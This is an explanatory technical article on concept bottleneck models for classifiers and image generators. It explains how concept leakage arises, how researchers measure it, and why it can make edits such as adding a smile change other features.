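# Concept Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Generative Models and Its Effect on Steering

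## Concept bottlenecks and how they steer a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new ones. A concept bottleneck generative model (CBGM) passes its internal state, the list of numbers from which it will build the picture, through a layer of named concepts. A concept is a human-readable property with a label in the training data, such as "smiling" or "wavy hair". A user can read the layer to see which properties the picture will have, and can overwrite an entry to change the picture. In practice, the layer often carries more information than its labels account for, which researchers call leakage. As a result, editing "smiling" may do nothing, or may also change the hair.

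### The concept bottleneck classifier

The design comes from classifiers. By 2009, researchers were identifying faces and animals by predicting their attributes and classifying from those attributes alone, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. Its opening example is a radiologist who uses a model to help grade knee arthritis and wants to know whether the grade would still be severe if the model had found no bone spur. She can't test this with a network that predicts the grade directly from pixels.

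A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The function g takes an input x and returns one value for each of k concepts, and the function f takes those k values and returns the label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so x affects the label only through the concepts. Resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between each neuron's output and its concept's label turns an ordinary network into a CBM. Every training example therefore needs concept labels c as well as a final label y, but the trained model needs only the input.

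Suppose the task is to decide whether a portrait is acceptable as a passport photo. Then g takes the portrait as input and returns values for "smiling", "eyes open" and "glasses", and f uses only those values to classify the portrait as acceptable or not.

Koh and colleagues trained the two halves in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from photographs, f learns to predict the label from the true concept labels, and the two meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, g learns first in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising a single sum over the training examples:

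task loss of f(g(x)) + λ × concept loss of g(x)

The number λ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to label accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that does not use the concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

In independent training, f learns from true concept labels but in use receives g's uncertain estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch, along with a tendency to weaker predictions, as a drawback of a method that keeps the concepts close to their human meaning. The advantage is that f cannot come to depend on anything except the concepts, because it had nothing else to learn from. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training f on g's outputs, but f can then use any pattern in those outputs. It also makes corrections harder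 to judge, because a user does not necessarily know what values g typically produces, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues of more than 100 papers on these models. In joint training, g can also learn to produce patterns that help f, because errors on the label change g too. For example, if the camera angle helps to predict the label, g can reduce the loss by encoding information about the angle in the number for "smiling".

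### Three kinds of generator and where the layer sits

A generator produces an image instead of a label. The first part of the network produces an internal state, the concept layer turns that state into concept values, and the rest of the network generates the image from those values. Where the layer goes depends on how the generator works.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a photograph x into a distribution over short lists of numbers, usually a bell-shaped Gaussian, and the program draws one list, the latent vector z, from it. The decoder rebuilds the photograph from z. Training maximises

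E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second measures how far the encoder's distribution q lies from a simple fixed one, the prior p(z). Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain that the second term gives the space of latent vectors a smooth structure. After training, one can therefore discard the encoder, draw z from the prior and decode it into a new face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, who fitted concept layers to all three kinds of generator, made the concept layer the first layer of the decoder. The latent vector has to pass through "smiling" before the decoder draws anything.

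A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they compete. The generator G turns random noise z into a picture, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture came from the training photographs. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, compares G to counterfeiters and D to the police. Training adjusts D to raise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where x is a training photograph, and adjusts G to lower it. The concept layer's output is the input to G. A random noise vector has no concept label for the layer to learn from, so Ismail and colleagues borrow an encoder from the VAE. The encoder turns a labelled photograph into a latent vector, and the layer learns from that photograph's labels.

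A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training corrupts a photograph over many small steps, each of which slightly scales down the previous picture's pixel values and adds fresh Gaussian noise: x_i = α_i·x_(i−1) + β_i·ε. A network learns to predict the noise in a picture at any stage. To generate a face, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the predicted noise, and repeats until a clean picture remains. The network is typically a U-Net, which condenses the picture towards its middle and then expands it. Ismail and colleagues insert the concept layer just after the middle block. This bottleneck restricts information less than one in a VAE, because the partly denoised picture passes from one step to the next without going through the concept layer.

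Researchers can also insert a concept layer at an intermediate point in an existing generator, as *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) proposes.

### Intervention

Intervening on a concept means overwriting its value and running the rest of the model on the new value. If the passport classifier wrongly labels a grimace as a smile, a clerk sets "smiling" to 0 and f recomputes the decision. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes only the concept's value inside the model. In their example, swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, yet correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade.

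In a face generator, the same operation is usually used to change the image, whereas the clerk was correcting an error and could determine the right value from the photograph. Someone who sets "smiling" to 1 in a generator wants a smile that the internal state would not have produced. The new value has to produce that smile alongside the layer's other values, which still belong to an unsmiling face, without changing anything else in the image. The model's steerability is how often the requested concept appears.

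The right number to write is not always obvious. If the layer holds probabilities, 1 means smiling. The sequential and joint classifiers of Koh and colleagues instead pass on logits, unbounded scores that an S-shaped function converts to probabilities. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so the user has to pick a number that is large enough to indicate smiling but still within the range f was trained on. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* uses a pair of logits for each yes-or-no concept, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". Knab and colleagues point out that setting a value to zero is also ambiguous, because a zero can mean weak evidence of a concept, evidence against it, or no information.

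### Soft or hard, deterministic or probabilistic

A concept layer can pass on soft or hard concepts. A soft concept is a continuous value, such as a probability, a logit or an embedding (a list of numbers) weighted by a probability. A hard concept is either 0 or 1. The simplest way to get hard concepts is to apply a threshold. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) converts predicted values of 0.5 or more to 1 and lower values to 0.

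The other choice is whether the layer is deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic layer always gives the same output for a given internal state. A probabilistic layer defines a distribution over concept values and samples from it, so the same state can give different values on different runs.

The word "probability" invites confusion here. A layer that computes a probability of 0.83 for "smiling" and hands the number 0.83 to the decoder is deterministic, because the same state will give 0.83 every time. For that one internal state, the four combinations look like this:

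| | Deterministic layer | Probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft concept | Passes on 0.83 every time | Draws a continuous value each time, perhaps 0.79 and then 0.86 |
| Hard concept | Passes on 1 every time, since 0.83 is above 0.5 | Draws 1 in about 83 runs of 100, and 0 in the others |

Soft deterministic layers are the most common. Among the probabilistic designs, Knab and colleagues describe one from 2023 that represents each concept as a distribution, samples from it, and scores the samples by comparing them with learned examples of the concept's presence and absence. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also puts a distribution in the bottleneck, and notes the similarity to the VAE, whose latent vector is sampled from a Gaussian. The survey sorts all these designs into continuous, discrete and distributional, with some hybrids. This is convenient for a catalogue, but it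 combines two independent choices, whether concept values are continuous or discrete and whether they are deterministic or probabilistic.

*A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models* (Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) replaces deterministic soft concepts with a layer that estimates probabilities for binary variables and passes on hard concepts. A hard concept, being 0 or 1, carries at most one bit, while a real number can carry far more. A deterministic layer needs an internal state to work on, so the user has to start from a face and alter it. With a probability distribution over concept values, the user can instead start from the concepts, ask for "smiling" and no glasses, and sample a face to match. Because the new layer is both hard and probabilistic, either change could be the reason if it steers better than a soft deterministic one.

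### Why the concept list is never complete

For a classifier, a short list of concepts may be enough. The knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues come with ten clinical variables that radiologists use to assign the arthritis grade. Knab and colleagues call a concept set complete when it captures all the information the task requires, so that the input x adds nothing to the prediction of the label y once the concepts c are known (y ⊥ x | c).

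A generator has to get every pixel right, and no realistic list of concepts contains enough information for that. Ismail and colleagues give the example of a face, where one might label hair colour, eye colour and skin tone but could hardly label every aspect of the picture. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, labels each picture with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. But even a small colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the attributes leave most of them open because they don't specify details such as the pattern on a shirt, how the light falls or the exact distance between the eyes. A decoder with only those 40 values as input, and no source of randomness, would draw the same picture for any two people with the same attributes.

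Designers therefore add an unlabelled channel, a part of the bottleneck that carries whatever the named concepts leave out. Different papers call it the unknown embedding, the residual or the unsupervised neurons. In the face generator, it would hold the person's identity, the pose and the background.

The unlabelled channel makes good pictures possible, but it also gives the decoder a second source of information. Koh and colleagues had already described the problem in classifiers, where a user cannot change one concept in isolation if the label predictor sees the raw input as well as the concepts. Suppose the unlabelled channel of the face generator also records the shape of the mouth. If the user sets "smiling" to 1 while the channel still describes a neutral mouth, the decoder gets contradictory inputs. It will probably follow the channel if the channel was more reliable during training.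 Lai and colleagues describe an extreme case in ordinary VAEs, where a decoder powerful enough to model the data without z can end up ignoring z, so changing z has no effect on the picture. Ismail and colleagues add a training penalty to discourage overlap between the unlabelled channel and the named concepts.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in the concept layer's values beyond what the true concept labels contain. For example, if the layer tends to output 0.83 for photographs labeled "smiling" when the light comes from the left and 0.91 when it comes from the right, the value for "smiling" also contains information about the lighting.

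*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to soft concepts and explains it geometrically. The concept predictor projects the data onto a space with far fewer dimensions, and some of the data's original structure survives as small differences between continuous values. Knab and colleagues note that when the concept set is incomplete, information with no concept of its own may also end up spread across the existing concepts. Concept sets for image generators are always incomplete. An unlabelled channel can carry the extra information, but does not by itself keep it out of the slot for "smiling".

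Researchers have formal measures of leakage, but a simple example shows the practical harm. Suppose the decoder has learned to infer lighting from small variations in the value for "smiling". A user who sets that value to 1 erases those variations. The new value may change the lighting by accident, or it may be unlike any value the decoder was trained on. The resulting image may show a smile under different lighting, or no smile at all. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in classifiers, where the label predictor relies on the leaked information instead of the concepts, which worsens both the explanation and the effect of an intervention. The user can't see the problem by looking at the layer, because the slot is still labelled "smiling" and its value still looks like an ordinary probability.

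## How leakage was found in classifiers, and how binary concepts reduce it

A leaking concept layer looks normal, so researchers first found leakage indirectly. They gave a classifier too few concepts for its task, worked out how accurate it could be if it knew only the true values of those concepts, and checked whether it did better.

### One concept in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran this check on the knee X-ray dataset used by Koh and colleagues, where the task is to predict an arthritis grade from ten clinical concepts. They reduced the concept layer to one concept and repeated the training for each of the ten. For comparison, they built an "oracle", a predictor that receives only the true value of that concept. The oracle's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept,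 while the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50.

The contrast is greatest for the tenth concept. Its true value is the least useful for predicting the grade, with an oracle error of 0.80, yet the joint model built on it had the lowest error of the ten, 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts did only slightly better, at 0.42, so a single slot labeled as one clinical sign must have carried most of what the model could get from the X-ray about the grade.

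The sequential models came much closer to the oracle, because the concept predictor g learns its concepts before the label is used. But Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that both joint and sequential models use the predicted concepts as proxies for information about the label. On bird photographs, they compared how much each concept mattered to a model's predictions with how much it mattered to the oracle's. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.24 for the joint model and 0.47 for the sequential model. The X-ray errors may reflect the same problem. Sequential and independent models share the same g, yet the sequential model had the lower error for all ten concepts. Part of that gap may be harmless, because a label predictor f that trains on g's outputs can correct for g's systematic errors. But f may also have learned to use extra information in those outputs.

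### Telling odd from even without the digits

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. Their true values therefore gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, and a classifier that used only those values would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained g on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained f on the probabilities that g produced. The resulting model was right 69% of the time.

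The information was in small differences between low probabilities. For example, a 7 and a 0 both get a low probability of being a 4, but the two probabilities differ. In this experiment, the values for "is a 4" roughly followed each picture's position along the main direction in which the pictures varied (a correlation of −0.72), and that position alone is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

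*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reproduces the effect in two dimensions. The data form four clusters. A horizontal line separates the two clusters where the concept is true from the two where it is false, and on each side one cluster lies about one unit from the line and the other about two. The simplest concept predictor learns that line and passes a point's signed distance from it through an S-shaped function. With a slope of one, the clusters get concept values of roughly 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Their labels, in that order, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. The label can be predicted from these soft values, but not from hard values, which record only whether the soft value is above 0.5. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier got 86% of labels right from the soft values and 50% from the hard ones.

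In the same way, two smiling faces under different lighting can get different values for "smiling" because they lie at different distances from the boundary.

The amount of leakage depends on details of the network that are unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy on the label. Accuracy rose to 95.9% with g's raw outputs, and to 89.5% when those outputs were squeezed between 0 and 1. A classifier's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task.

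### A spare slot does not absorb the leak

If information leaks because the concept list is incomplete, adding an unlabelled slot for the missing part might reduce the leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are true. Knowing only two of the concepts is enough to determine the label when they agree, which happens half of the time. When they disagree, one can only guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained model with slots for just those two concepts scored above 90%.

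The researchers then added a third slot with no label, hoping it would capture the missing concept. It did so in only some runs, and it sometimes also held information about the two named concepts. Even when all three concepts had their own labelled slots, each slot also held information about the other concepts. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The slots predicted each other's concepts with an AUC of around 0.65, although the concepts were independent.

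They also tried concept whitening, which forces the concept dimensions to be uncorrelated. They could still predict every concept from every dimension, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. The same can happen in image generators, which need an unlabelled channel.

### Putting a number on leakage

The experiments so far compare accuracies. Information theory offers a more general measure. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about a label y, in bits, and mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

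I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the hard concepts and ĉ for the soft values that the model passes on. The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hard concepts are known. The second is what remains once the soft values are known too. If the soft values add nothing, the difference is zero.

In the digit test, c is the same for every picture, and odd and even digits are equally common, so H(y | c) is one bit. A prediction that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty. The two slots therefore leaked at least 0.11 bits about whether a digit was odd or even, although their labels gave no information about this.

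These entropies are unknown for real data, so Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate them with two extra classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts alone, the other from the true concepts and the soft values together. The difference between their average log losses is the estimated leakage. In tests on artificial data where the researchers could control the amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, most steadily when the extra classifiers were XGBoost models, which are tree-based. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and shows that the method can be noisy on small samples.

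Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a different method to locate the leak. They first fit a decision tree to the hard concepts. Each branch ends in a group of examples that have the same hard values for the concepts tested along it. They then try to split that group further using the soft value of one of those concepts. Because the concept's hard value is the same throughout the group, any improvement must come from leaked information, and the tree shows which examples it affects.

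A later refinement splits the total into two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts give about the label, compared with true concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that one predicted concept gives about another, as when the slots in the three-concept experiment predicted their neighbours. Both scores predict well how a classifier behaves under intervention, so they are useful as a warning before anyone relies on the model.

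All these measures count only information that is relevant to a label or to another concept. If the "smiling" slot of the passport classifier encodes the colour of the wall behind the person, and that colour is irrelevant to the decision, I(y; ĉ | c) does not count it. For a generator, every such detail is relevant because the output is the whole picture.

### Thresholds, votes and refusals

The four-cluster example suggests that rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would fix leakage, but rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* includes a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every example with label 0 and clear for every example with label 1. A hard model can't represent that uncertainty, and it scored 52%.

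The paper's remedy is to average many binary predictions for each input. It keeps dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, on when the model is in use, so the same input gives slightly different outputs each time. It then rounds each output to 0 or 1 and averages the results. On the dataset with the undeterminable concept, accuracy rose from 52% to 95%. On the original four clusters, where higher accuracy would have indicated leakage, it stayed at 50%. Averaging the soft outputs without rounding them brought the leakage back, with 84% accuracy on the four clusters.

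The votes separate uncertainty from position, at least on these small datasets. Whether they remove leakage depends on the definition. The classifier could infer from an evenly split vote that the label was 0, which it could not have inferred from the true concept, so the vote would count as leakage under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula. That formula is probably the better guide for someone who wants to edit a concept, because overwriting the averaged vote with a 1 destroys the information about the label, whether or not that information reflected real uncertainty.

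Marconato and colleagues proposed GlanceNets in 2022. According to Ragkousis and Parbhoo, the method rejects test examples that are prone to leakage. In the digit test, that would presumably mean refusing to classify a 7 from the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The method relies on an assumption about the distribution of the data to recognise such examples, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that this assumption may not hold in practice. Rejecting examples is also of little use in a face generator, since no list of concepts covers any face completely.

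*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the concepts continuous and limits the information in them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is worth having.

### Why hard models lost accuracy, and two repairs

Rounding concepts to binary values reduces leakage, but most designers stayed with soft concepts because they were more accurate. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced this advantage to two faults in the usual hard model that leakage compensates for in soft models.

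One cause of leakage is an incomplete concept set. Suppose an animal classifier has only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so a hard model can't distinguish them. A jointly trained soft model can give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, and the label predictor f will learn to use this difference to distinguish them.

The other fault is that the usual g predicts each concept separately. Suppose a photograph shows an animal half hidden in the grass, and g gives both "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5. The hard model of Havasi and colleagues draws 0s and 1s from these probabilities, passes each draw to f, and averages the resulting label predictions. Because the concepts are drawn separately, on average a quarter of the draws give the animal both fur and scales, and another quarter give it neither. A soft model instead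 passes both probabilities directly to f, which can learn what that pair usually means.

To fix the second fault, Havasi and colleagues make g autoregressive, so it predicts the concepts one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. If the user corrects a late concept, the model has already drawn the earlier ones without using the correction. It therefore gives more weight to the draws that made the corrected value likely.

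They tested the models on two datasets. CUB consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours. MIMIC-III holds hospital records, from which the model predicts an early warning score using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets are complete, so only the second fault applied. A prediction counts towards concept accuracy only if every concept is right.

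| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Patients: all concepts right | Patients: score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
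| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 predicted every concept correctly for only one bird in a thousand, yet it predicted the correct species for 82% of all birds. The autoregressive hard model had by far the most accurate concept predictions, and its species accuracy was within one percentage point of the best.

The plain hard model's lead over the soft models on birds is less reliable, because the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60. Longer training may explain much of the 20-point gap between the hard model and the soft independent model. These two models train g on the same objective, and they tie at 38.7% on the hospital data.

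The interventions give clearer evidence of leakage. When a user supplied correct concept values, the hard models improved, and so did the soft independent model, whose f had learned from true concept labels. The soft sequential and joint models, whose f had trained on g's soft outputs, improved little or got worse. They still mislabelled examples after the user had supplied every concept, even though the concept sets were complete.

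For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unlabelled binary concepts that learn whatever else helps predict the label. When they withheld some of the concepts from training, the side channel recovered the accuracy the hard model had lost. They also use it to derive a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. The side channel is unnecessary when the score is 1, and a low score means that important concepts are missing.

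Interventions stayed effective with the side channel in place, though on bird images they were weaker at first. However, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) treat an unrestricted side channel as a source of leakage, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo note that its contents are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts. A classifier can at least average out the side channel when a user wants an answer based only on the named concepts, but an image generator that did so would lose the face in the image.

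### Letting one concept inform another

The autoregressive model is slow, because it handles concepts one at a time. On the hospital data, a pass through the training set took 173 seconds instead of 27. It also has to fix an order for concepts that have no natural order. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids both problems by drawing all the concepts together. The network predicts a mean logit for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the logits vary together:

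η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), then c_j = 1 with probability σ(η_j)

Here η is the list of logits, N is a Gaussian distribution and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability. If "black crown" and "black throat" usually occur together in birds, their entry in Σ is positive, and a draw with a high logit for one tends to have a high logit for the other. The values that reach f are still 0s and 1s.

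When a user sets "black crown" to 1, the model picks the logit that best explains the 1 within the Gaussian's 99% confidence region, then updates the other logits as if it had observed that value. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this update is only approximate, because the user supplied the concept's value rather than its logit. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts. It has 6,328 separate entries for 112 concepts, and nearly 400,000 for the 892 concepts of one common test set. The more flexible version of the model predicts these entries anew for every image.

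The latent class model replaces the Gaussian with a set of K typical profiles. Each profile k has a weight π_k(x), which depends on the image, and gives each concept j its own probability p_kj(x). Within a profile the concepts are independent. The distribution over complete concept lists is the weighted mixture:

p(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · Π_j p_kj(x)^(c_j) · (1 − p_kj(x))^(1 − c_j)

A face model might have two profiles, "laughing" and "neutral", each with a weight of 0.5. In the laughing profile, "smiling" has a probability of 0.9 and "mouth open" 0.8. In the neutral profile, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Before any intervention, the probability of an open mouth is 0.5. If the user sets "smiling" to 1, the model updates the weights using exact Bayes' rule, which takes one multiplication per profile. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a smile under that profile gives 0.45 and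 0.05, which the model rescales to 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of an open mouth then rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

On the bird photographs, five corrections raised the latent class model's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for a plain hard model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday photographs, the first few corrections lowered the stochastic model's accuracy, while the latent class model improved steadily. The paper attributes the drop to the forced logit, because correcting a concept the model was very unsure of meant a large jump that also shifted unrelated concepts.

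In a classifier, all this only helps, because every concept has a right answer and correcting one helps to find the others. A user who edits a face may not want this. If asking for a smile also opens the mouth, the picture may look more natural, but a concept the user did not edit has changed.

### What a single bit can still hide

Each hard concept can carry at most one bit, which limits leakage, but the limit is loose when there are many concepts. Telling 200 bird species apart takes fewer than eight bits, and the layer for the bird photographs has 112 concepts. If training rewarded it, g could encode the species in eight of them, using a code unrelated to wings or beaks.

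Mahinpei and colleagues tested how well meaningless concepts could predict whether a digit was odd or even. They made each concept by randomly splitting the space of digit images in two and recording which side each image fell on. One concept gave 55.8% accuracy in hard form and 59.2% in soft form. A hundred gave 78.3% and 92.4%, and the soft form was more accurate at every number in between. Makonnen and colleagues cite this work as showing that hard concepts also leak, though less. Strictly, the test does not measure this, because the hard values appear to have been the invented concepts' own labels, in which case no information got past the labels. The test does show that a binary layer can support accurate predictions even when its concepts are meaningless.

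So the training method matters as much as the rounding. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues train g and f separately, so misreporting a concept does not reduce g's training loss. The latent class model also passes on hard concepts, but label errors help train its g, which can push g somewhat towards using the bits for something other than their concepts. Two terms in the model's training loss counteract this, one for concept accuracy and one that trains f on the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no leakage in its own tests.

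In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) check whether the bits mean what their names suggest by exchanging parts between models. They train several models separately on the same list of concepts, connect the g of one to the f of another, and measure the accuracy of the pair. Any f should work with any g if the bits represent the real concepts, but not if each model's g and f use the bits in a way specific to that model. They also score each g against the true labels, since a swap can fail simply because g is bad at recognising concepts.

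On the bird photographs, with full concept labels, swapping the parts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On an artificial task, the researchers gradually reduced the weight of the concept loss. The intact models stayed almost perfect, but the accuracy of the swapped pairs fell to chance, as did the agreement between g's outputs and the true concepts. Training one g with several f's at once roughly doubled the accuracy of swapped pairs in the leaky cases, presumably because a private code is harder to establish when it has to work for several f's.

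The swap test can miss a code that the models have in common. The LessWrong post *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* describes bird classifiers, trained end to end, that encoded extra information in their concept layers in very similar ways across runs. The similarity remained when only the concept layer was reinitialized, but not when the whole network was. Bird classifiers commonly start from the same pretrained network, so two of them could share a hidden code and pass the test. The extra information also seemed to be mainly in concepts that hardly vary, such as a marking that few birds have. A concept that is true of 5% of birds needs only about 0.29 bits on average, so even a hard slot has room for more than its label.

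## Why a soft concept can spoil an edit: a worked example

A classifier gains from extra information in its concept layer only if that information helps predict the label, but a face generator has to reproduce the whole photograph, so almost any extra detail in the concept values can lower its loss. Martínez-García and colleagues suggest that a concept layer may be harder to design for a generator than for a classifier, and this is probably one reason why.

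Classifiers show a milder form of the effect when their concept lists are too short. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, removed many of the concepts from five datasets. Even with the true values of the remaining concepts, accuracy could reach only 66% to 84%. They trained models on the short and the full lists at three levels of concept supervision. Their leakage scores were higher for the short lists in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

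For a generator, the whole picture X replaces the label in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula. The layer leaks if I(X; ĉ | c) is above zero, where c is the true concept labels and ĉ is the values that the layer passes on. This test is strict enough that a layer leaks if it gives a faint smile 0.80 and a broad one 0.95, because the label records only that both people are smiling.

The calculations below use invented numbers. They illustrate how an edit can go wrong and are not experimental findings.

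### A smile score that also records hair colour

Suppose that half of the faces in a collection are smiling and half have light hair, that the two properties are independent, and that only "smiling" has a label. The concept layer passes one score to the decoder. After training, the score takes four values, and a user then reverses the smile in each face by setting the score to 1 or 0:

| Original face | Original score | Edited score | Nearest score seen in training | Resulting face |
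|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair, not smiling | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | Light hair, smiling |
| Light hair, not smiling | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 | Light hair, smiling |
| Dark hair, smiling | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 | Dark hair, not smiling |
| Light hair, smiling | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | Dark hair, not smiling |

Thresholding the original scores at 0.5 classifies every smile correctly, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the scores take four equally likely values, so they carry 2 bits of information. One bit is the smile label and the other is the hair colour, so I(X; ĉ | c) is 1 bit.

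The decoder never received a score of exactly 1 during training. If it treats an unfamiliar score like the nearest familiar one, it draws the face for 0.99, which has light hair. The dark-haired person then gets the requested smile, but their hair turns light. Every edit in the table succeeds by the usual measure of steerability, yet half of them change the hair. A user who knew the code could have written 0.90 instead of 1, but the code can't be inferred from the slot's name.

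Parisini and colleagues found a comparable gap between accuracy and editability in trained classifiers. On computer-drawn images of 3D shapes, two models that differed only in the weight on the concept loss (0.1 or 0.01) both predicted the concepts and labels perfectly, to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with the weight of 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy that the true concepts allow.

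### Why training favours the leak

Hair colour gets into the smile score because storing it there lowers the total loss. The concept loss for one face is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the correct answer, measured in nats. A layer that did not leak could give every smiling face a smile probability of 0.99 and every other face 0.01, for a loss of −ln 0.99, about 0.010. The leaking layer has the same loss on half of the faces, but on the other half it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.90, for a loss of 0.105. Its average loss is 0.058, so storing the hair colour raises the concept loss by about 0.048 nats per face.

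Encoding the hair colour in the score improves reconstruction. Without any information about the hair, the best a decoder can do is assign light and dark a probability of one half each, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A decoder that can recover the colour from the score avoids some or all of that loss.

The generators of Ismail and colleagues learn both tasks at once. Their training loss is the generator's ordinary loss plus α times the concept loss, with a third term for the unlabelled channel. Leaving that term aside, the leak lowers the total whenever

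0.693 > α × 0.048

which holds until α reaches about 14.5. At any lower weight, a generator that follows its training objective perfectly will mix hair colour into the smile score.

The figure of 14.5 depends on the invented scores, and a real generator could easily have a higher threshold. For example, the layer could separate the two hair colours by a smaller gap, with scores of 0.98 and 0.99 for smiling faces and 0.01 and 0.02 for the others. Leakage would then add only 0.005 nats to the concept loss, and the threshold would rise to about 137. The benefit of leakage can also be larger. The calculation treats hair colour as a single prediction, but many VAE decoders assign a probability to each pixel separately. If 100 black-or-white pixels depended on the hair colour, not knowing it would add 69.3 nats to such a decoder's loss. With the original scores, leakage would then lower the total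 loss up to a weight of about 1,450.

In practice, a network can't reliably distinguish arbitrarily small differences, and training doesn't always find the best solution. Parisini and colleagues found that raising the weight on the concept loss in classifiers reduced leakage, but leakage levelled off above zero, and its minimum was higher for logits than for probabilities. Above a weight of about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more again. A heavier concept loss is therefore a partial remedy even in classifiers, where there is less to gain from leaking.

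This argument depends on hair colour having no other route to the decoder. If an unlabelled channel already carries hair colour, storing it in the smile score as well adds 0.048 nats to the loss with no benefit.

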